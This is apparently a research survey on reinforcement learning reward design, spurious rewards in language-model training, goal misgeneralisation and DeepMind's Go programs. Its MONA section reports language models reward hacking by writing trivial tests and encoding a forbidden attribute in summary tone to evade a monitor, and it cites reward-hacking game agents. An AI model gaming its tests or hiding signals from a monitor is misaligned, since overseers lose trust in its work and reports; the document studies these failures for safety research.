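Both Qwen models did best when they received only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained them on questions joined directly to answers. Llama and DeepSeek models, however, were more likely to answer the question when it came in a suitable template.

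The template affects how much reinforcement learning seems to achieve. With a suitable set of training questions, the smaller model reached about 40% from all three starting points. This was a gain of 32 percentage points with the R1 template, but only 7 without a template. Much of the training with the R1 template went into recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

The template also changed which training questions worked. The model needed a broad set of questions to do well with the R1 template, but with the Qwen template it did best after training on easy grade-school questions, which nearly doubled its accuracy on the harder tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that this training strengthened correct reasoning the model could already do rather than teaching it new mathematics.

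### Why random rewards raised some scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
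| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen models by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though the coin toss carried no information about mathematics. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or became worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. The Qwen gains also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

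Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were meaningless. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Switching to code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain in accuracy, and the rest must have come from higher accuracy in answers with code, answers without it, or both.

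The first version of the paper did not establish the mechanism. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO, which limits changes in the model's probabilities, not the rewards. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 2% can therefore rise only to 2.4% before the push stops. One with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but a downward push stops at 72%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so these limits could leave a net push towards whatever the model already does most. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, reports that the results of tests without clipping fitted this explanation.

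The starting prompt may account for much of the gain. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt template. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model before reinforcement learning scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with that template and 69.0% without one. Shao and colleagues' training with coin-toss rewards brought it to 70.8%, hardly better than removing the template, though the comparison is rough because the two studies tested the model somewhat differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the official template lowers the model's starting score, and that random rewards add little to a version of the model that already follows instructions. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

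Another explanation is data contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that after training on meaningless rewards, the contaminated model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. It hypothesizes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

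Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, so contamination in Qwen models cannot fully explain the effect. They note that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards.

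More recent work looks at what the model can already do when training begins. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that the input can prompt useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

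An improvement after training with correct rewards does not prove that the rewards caused it. On MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than rewards assigned by coin toss. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new methods on several model families and including meaningless rewards as a control.

### A short horizon chosen for safety

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets the discount factor to 0 to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and in a multi-step hack, an early action makes a later reward easier to obtain. Most designers who lower the discount factor want faster learning or shorter answers instead.

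In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another for the share of tests its code passed. It earned nothing for making the tests thorough. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 1 point in the first step, and the code might then pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones.

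| Tests | First reward | Second reward | Total | First reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises total reward has an incentive to write trivial tests. Setting γ to 0 removes this incentive because the first step is then judged only by its own reward.

An agent that ignored the future completely would be little use on long tasks. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", therefore adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer approves in advance. Unlike a potential-based reward, this approval is meant to change the best policy.

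Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and ten random seeds per method. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. They earned high rewards, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned lower rewards and wrote better code.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant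 than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, performance fell sharply for the ordinary model but not for the MONA model. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a grid world with two boxes earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, but the episode ended if a camera detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by first using one to block the camera. Agents that optimised only one step ahead did not learn this trick, but agents with long enough horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent finish the task without learning the trick.

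The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the first step was again rewarded for its effect on the second.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer chooses what counts as a step. Here a step was a complete response of many tokens, so setting γ to 0 between responses did not shorten the planning within one. Smaller steps would prevent more hacks but give the overseer more to judge.

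The main drawback is that an agent trained this way will usually earn less reward than an ordinary one and has no incentive to learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, for which it could be worthwhile to give up some performance.

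## Surveys of reward design and tests of what agents learned to pursue

MONA's designers chose a short horizon deliberately and measured its effects, but most reward design is less systematic. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

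Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people who had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The evaluation objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

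A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the evaluation objective exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. All but one of the participants added other rewards anyway. One of them chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
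| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent maximises the sum of these rewards, although the numbers look sensible as ratings of each situation. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be at most nine steps from the water. At that distance, the agent earns 0.3 points per step on the way to the food, earns 1 point per step for about ten steps of eating until it becomes thirsty, and loses 1 point per step on the way back. The total is about 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 8.4 points in the same time. The best policy is therefore never to eat, which scores 0 on the evaluation objective.

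The intended policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Most participants treated rewards as ratings of how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. Participants spent an hour on an unfamiliar toy task, so their error rate can't be taken as that of published work, but real tasks are also much harder to specify.

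### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error can also fit it to the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training, then changed a setting and ranked them again. They also used 107 reward functions written by participants to compare algorithms. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

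| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO or Double DQN | −0.04 |
| A2C or Double DQN | −0.01 |

One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it avoided hunger for about 47 of 200 steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but for only about 6 when γ was 0.99.

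The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Among 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The bar was fairly low, since an advantage of four steps per episode with one algorithm was enough. The rank correlations are stronger evidence, though they come from the same small task.

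A removal experiment can thus be unfair to the reduced system if the designer tuned the reward for the full one. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn. They also suggest that automated reward design should search for the reward and the algorithm's settings together.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

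Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited 19 papers and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other teams for the missing details. All eight teams that explained how they designed their reward had used trial and error.

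The audit uses eight checks. Four of them identify definite problems:

- The reward includes guidance on how to drive, without any guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
- It ranks two drives in the opposite order from people.
- It makes risks worthwhile that people would not accept.
- Trained agents exploit a loophole in it.

The other four are warning signs: the reward omits an outcome that matters, it counts the same outcome twice, its designers tuned it by watching agents learn, or the paper does not fully describe the problem.

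At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, for example to keep the car in the centre of its lane or discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

To check how a reward ranks different drives, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted up to 2 points for leaving the lane and at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the parked car would score 0 and the car that crashes halfway would score about 500.

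| Drive | Progress | Speed | Penalties | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h | 500 | 3 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 1,003 |

Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of those seven was for a racing video game, where a crash causes no physical injury.

This does not mean that a well-trained agent would crash on purpose, since a safe arrival earns about twice as much. The problem is how much risk the reward makes worthwhile. Knox and colleagues calculated this for the two rewards that passed the comparison. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. They estimated returns of −1 for waiting until time runs out, −10.1 for a crash and 0.8 for success. If p is the probability of success,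 setting off and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives a p of about 0.83, so the agent should set off even if it would crash on nearly one attempt in six. The designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1,800 to make waiting the better choice whenever the crash risk is above one in a thousand.

The other reward was stricter, but it still made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed about once per kilometre. The researchers estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

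A severe penalty could teach a beginning agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Their calculations assume a speed and route length and omit discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But the gaps are so large that modest changes to speed or route length would not reverse the rankings. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review of driving rewards, found no comprehensive way to validate a reward function other than the eight checks, but described some of them as impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

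### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loophole in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

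DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The boat agent did well by the score its designers had chosen, whereas the PopArt agent in Time Pilot lowered its final score by pursuing early points.

One case is enough to show that a reasonable-looking reward can have a high-scoring strategy that nobody wanted, and that an agent can find it. It cannot show which algorithms or settings make such failures more likely, or how common they are, especially since people are more likely to publish a striking failure than an uneventful success. OpenAI does not report how many agents it trained or which algorithm it used. It suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback, but does not test whether either would have prevented the problem.

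### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how much training reward the agent earns when it misbehaves. It earns a lot if the training objective is wrong, as in the boat race, but little if the agent learned the wrong objective. Correcting the reward would help the boat agent, but the CoinRun agent needs different training levels.

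*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, so its levels vary widely in obstacles and difficulty. But in all 100,000 levels on which Langosco and colleagues trained their agent, the start and the coin were at opposite ends. This fixed layout was an unstated bias, because the agent could earn as much reward by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin.

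*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one, and this agent will do badly wherever the goals require different behaviour. The reward then cannot determine which goal the agent learns, so that depends on biases in the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or provide more frequent feedback.

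The success rate alone may not show whether an agent learned to pursue the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent still got the coin in 59% of levels after the researchers moved it. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because an agent can easily run into the coin on its way through the level. The ordinary agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters.

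### Varying what used to be fixed

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In those levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, going right is not enough. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

A small amount of variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese randomly within increasingly large regions around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

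Designers also have to know which feature to vary. In another maze, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The objects' positions varied during training, but there were always twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing, when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

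### Finding out which goal an agent follows

To test which goal an agent learned, researchers change a feature that stayed constant in training so that two possible goals require different behaviour, then see which goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

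The agent's value function had learned to give its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A designer who looked only at these estimates would have inferred the wrong goal for the policy.

In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

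*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The two experiments used different objects and mazes, so neither result provides a general rule about which feature a network will favour.

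The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agent gave less weight to what was new about the second goal. An agent's behaviour on its latest task therefore only partly predicts what it will pursue elsewhere.

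### Atari games that became easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, which alters games by changing values in the console's memory. Most of its more than 200 variations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The researchers tested six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on altered versions of 15 games without training them further. About 130 people each played one game and its variation.

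People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents did worse on most of the variations. The performance of IMPALA, the most robust agent, dropped by more than 50% in 10 games. But across a wider set of 17 games, IMPALA's average on the variations was above the expert human level.

The comparison with people is not quite equal, because participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game and the agents could not. Practice may explain part of the human improvement, but it does not explain why the agents got worse.

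More recent work makes such tests easier to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games as editable code, so researchers can change features that HackAtari cannot, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games usually did worse on altered versions and rarely did better. Training an agent from images for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can quickly test whether more varied training helps. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 of the original games and includes HackAtari variations in its evaluation.

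### Lost skill or a different goal

An agent that scores low in an altered game may have lost the ability to play rather than learned a different goal. The CoinRun result is convincing evidence of a different goal because the agent still avoids obstacles and reliably reaches a particular place. An agent that fails to cross the road in Freeway when all the cars have stopped shows no comparable skill.

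Delfosse and colleagues respond that their variations make the games easier, so greater difficulty cannot explain the failures. But a scene that is easier for a person may still be unfamiliar to a neural network. The Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle instead of the ball had learned an unreliable way to return the ball rather than a different goal.

Kangaroo is harder to classify. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey, but agents tend to fight monkeys instead. The game awards points for both, so the agents may have learned what they were rewarded for. With clipped rewards, punching a monkey would earn as much as reaching the joey. To tell whether the reward or the learned goal is wrong, researchers would need to compare the returns for fighting and climbing, as Knox and colleagues did for driving.

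Skill and goal are also harder to distinguish in agents that set their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it. An agent that misjudges its own abilities can therefore choose the wrong target.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate the two failures by estimating whether an agent's path is more likely to come from something pursuing a goal or from a simple set of fixed reactions. In a grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the old goal location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

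Another option is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, which choose actions through explicit conditions. In a small grid where the goal and the lava never moved during training, people could tell from the tree that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A later policy solved versions with random positions and was still readable.

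## Comparisons of successive game-playing systems and the dispute over built-in knowledge

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so designers of programs for these games do not have to invent a reward. They can still build in knowledge of how to win, such as records of expert games. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind removed more and more of this knowledge from its programs. People disagree about how much should be built into learning systems, and both sides draw on DeepMind's results.

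### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had a policy network that first learned to predict human experts' moves and a value network that estimated who would win. Their inputs included hand-designed features. The program also judged positions by quickly playing them out to the end, a technique called rollouts.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. To choose a move, it used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats three steps 1,600 times:

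1. From the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, and so on. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. When the search reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, the network estimates how likely each next move is and who will win.
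3. The search adds this estimate to the average Q of every move along the path.

The bonus is

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried the moves in a position 100 times in total. A move with a P of 0.5, a Q of 0.1 and 80 visits scores 0.1 + 5/81, or about 0.16. A move with a P of 0.2, a Q of 0 and 4 visits scores 2/5 = 0.4, so the search tries that one next. After each game, the network learns to predict the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

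AlphaGo Zero was still given the rules of Go, which it needed to look ahead. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, so its designers also trained it on all eight versions of each position. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack these symmetries, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues did not use them in AlphaZero, which learned all three games with almost identical settings (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

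Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, then removed the rules from the search. Their program, MuZero, turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move it considers, it predicts the next hidden state, the reward, the value and the likely next moves. The hidden state need not resemble a board, as long as these predictions are accurate.

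| Program | What the designers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Board symmetries, tuning for each game | Beat a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Rules during the search | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly stronger in Go |

Because MuZero did not need to be given the rules, it could also learn Atari games, and it outscored the previous best agent in 42 of 57. It still discounted future rewards and repeated each action four times.

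### What else changed between versions

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory alone is weak evidence about the effect of removing human knowledge, because the network and training method also changed. The intermediate program AlphaGo Master helps separate these changes because it had the new network, search and training method but kept the human games, hand-made features and rollouts. The table uses Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

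| Program | Human knowledge | New network and training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | No | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a more modern type of network added over 600 points and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 using 4 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so computing power during the match does not explain the result.

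AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. This is the best evidence that human knowledge had become a handicap, although it does not show whether Master's use of human games, handcrafted features or rollouts caused the difference. The researchers also trained the same kind of network only to imitate human players. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

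AlphaZero's win over AlphaGo Zero is harder to credit to the removal of knowledge. The 60–40 score could be chance, since two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided in about one in 18 matches of 100 games, though Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, later reported a similar 61%. More importantly, AlphaZero learned from 21 million games of self-play, generated on 5,000 chips, while AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million. Go's symmetries are exact, so ignoring them is unlikely to improve play, whereas discarding human games might, because they contain mistakes. Hessel and colleagues cite AlphaZero's strength in Go as a benefit of removing built-in knowledge, but the extra games are an equally plausible cause.

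In chess, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading program with a hand-made evaluation of positions. The two programs also differed in their search and hardware. According to the 2017 paper, some of the chess techniques AlphaZero left out would probably have made it stronger. The match therefore shows that hand-made chess knowledge was unnecessary, but not that it was harmful.

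MuZero's learned model could at best equal the real rules, and it apparently did so in Go. MuZero played at least as well as AlphaZero even when both had 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in MuZero's training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's slight lead came from reusing computation from one step of the search to the next.

### The case for building in less

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that 70 years of AI research show a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a method that makes better use of computation. In chess and Go, search and learning overtook programs built on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

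Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who plan around their current computers see human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve performance, but a general method improves with every new generation of hardware. Building in knowledge also takes time away from work on general methods and can make a system too complicated to benefit from more computation. Sutton would build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, that let a system discover knowledge.

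Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to language models trained on human text and human ratings. If an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. MONA has this limit by design, for the sake of safety. Silver and Sutton would rather reward consequences, for example by asking people whether a cake tasted good instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

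### What the programs still had built in

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) objects to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Its designers built in the rules of Go, tree search, and convolutional layers that let the network recognise a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari agent had neither tree search nor built-in rules, and Marcus assumes it would have failed at Go. On this view, AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because it had more of the right structure built in.

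Later measurements support Marcus on tree search. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without searching, over 2,000 points below the full program. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with ordinary Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

Marcus also expected that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either type of program had alone. MuZero only partly met this expectation, since it needed extra components to learn a model but did not need the games' rules.

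Some of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Marcus treats tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton considers search a general method that designers should keep. Convolution is a harder case for Sutton. He says designers should not build in ideas about space or symmetry, but he also notes that successful vision systems rely on convolution.

A week later, the roboticist Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems move human effort elsewhere instead of eliminating it, because people still design the network, assemble the training data and write the labels. His example is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Collecting enough labelled images to teach the network this would also be a way of building in knowledge. Brooks therefore wants researchers to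 compare everything each approach requires, including human work, computation and energy.

By that measure, a general design has an advantage if people can reuse it. MuZero used the same basic design for three board games and 57 Atari games, but it had to be trained separately for each game.

### How people play without familiar clues

People learn new video games far faster than reinforcement learning agents do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this advantage comes from prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, and takes a key to a door. They then changed its appearance or controls without changing the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

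| Version of the game | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
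| All these visual clues hidden | 20 |

The 20-minute average may understate how hard the last version was, because many players gave up.

The pictures also helped people work out the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when plain blocks replaced the pictures.

Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement learning agent as a control, testing it on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning or location of objects made no significant difference to the agent, so those versions of the game were probably not harder in themselves. But the agent needed almost twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional layers, which work best when the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

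Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and earned almost four times as much.

The experiment shows that people rely heavily on what they already know, but it does not show that designers have to write such knowledge into an agent by hand. People may have learned much of it from experience, and Dubey and colleagues suggest that agents could also learn it by carrying knowledge from one task to the next.

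### How many tasks, and how much practice

Whether built-in knowledge is worthwhile depends partly on how many tasks a system must handle. Assuming that the board is symmetric saves training data in a program that plays only Go, but the assumption is wrong for chess. The Atari settings in the 2019 study likewise worked well on Atari but transferred poorly to simulated robots. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program could be both general and strong. Marcus, however, argues that success at two-player games with no chance or hidden information is weak evidence about other kinds of task. MuZero handled a wider range of tasks, but its designers did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

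The amount of practice available matters just as much. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 5,700 years to play the 21 million games from which AlphaZero learned Go. Self-play in a simulator makes this many games possible, and a lost game does no damage. Marcus gives the opposite example of a young ibex on a cliff, which cannot safely learn about falling by trial and error. Real robots face a similar problem. Even in simulation, the robot hand learned nothing useful once researchers removed the designed reward.

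### Knowing how to win and what counts as winning

DeepMind removed knowledge of how to play well, but in every version people still defined success. AlphaGo Zero was designed to maximise its probability of winning. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero's designers gave a win 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a program can choose between a risky and a safe style of play:

| Style | Wins | Draws | Losses | Chance of winning | AlphaZero's scoring | 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw |
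|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.2 |
| Safe | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 1.1 |

The safe style is better under AlphaZero's scoring and worse under the other two. Millions more games would give the program better estimates of these percentages, but would not reveal which scoring its users wanted. Designers don't need to supply moves to a program that discovers better ones than they know, but they still have to supply the goal, because self-play provides no information about what people value. They also have to supply the goal when a machine discovers the learning rule.

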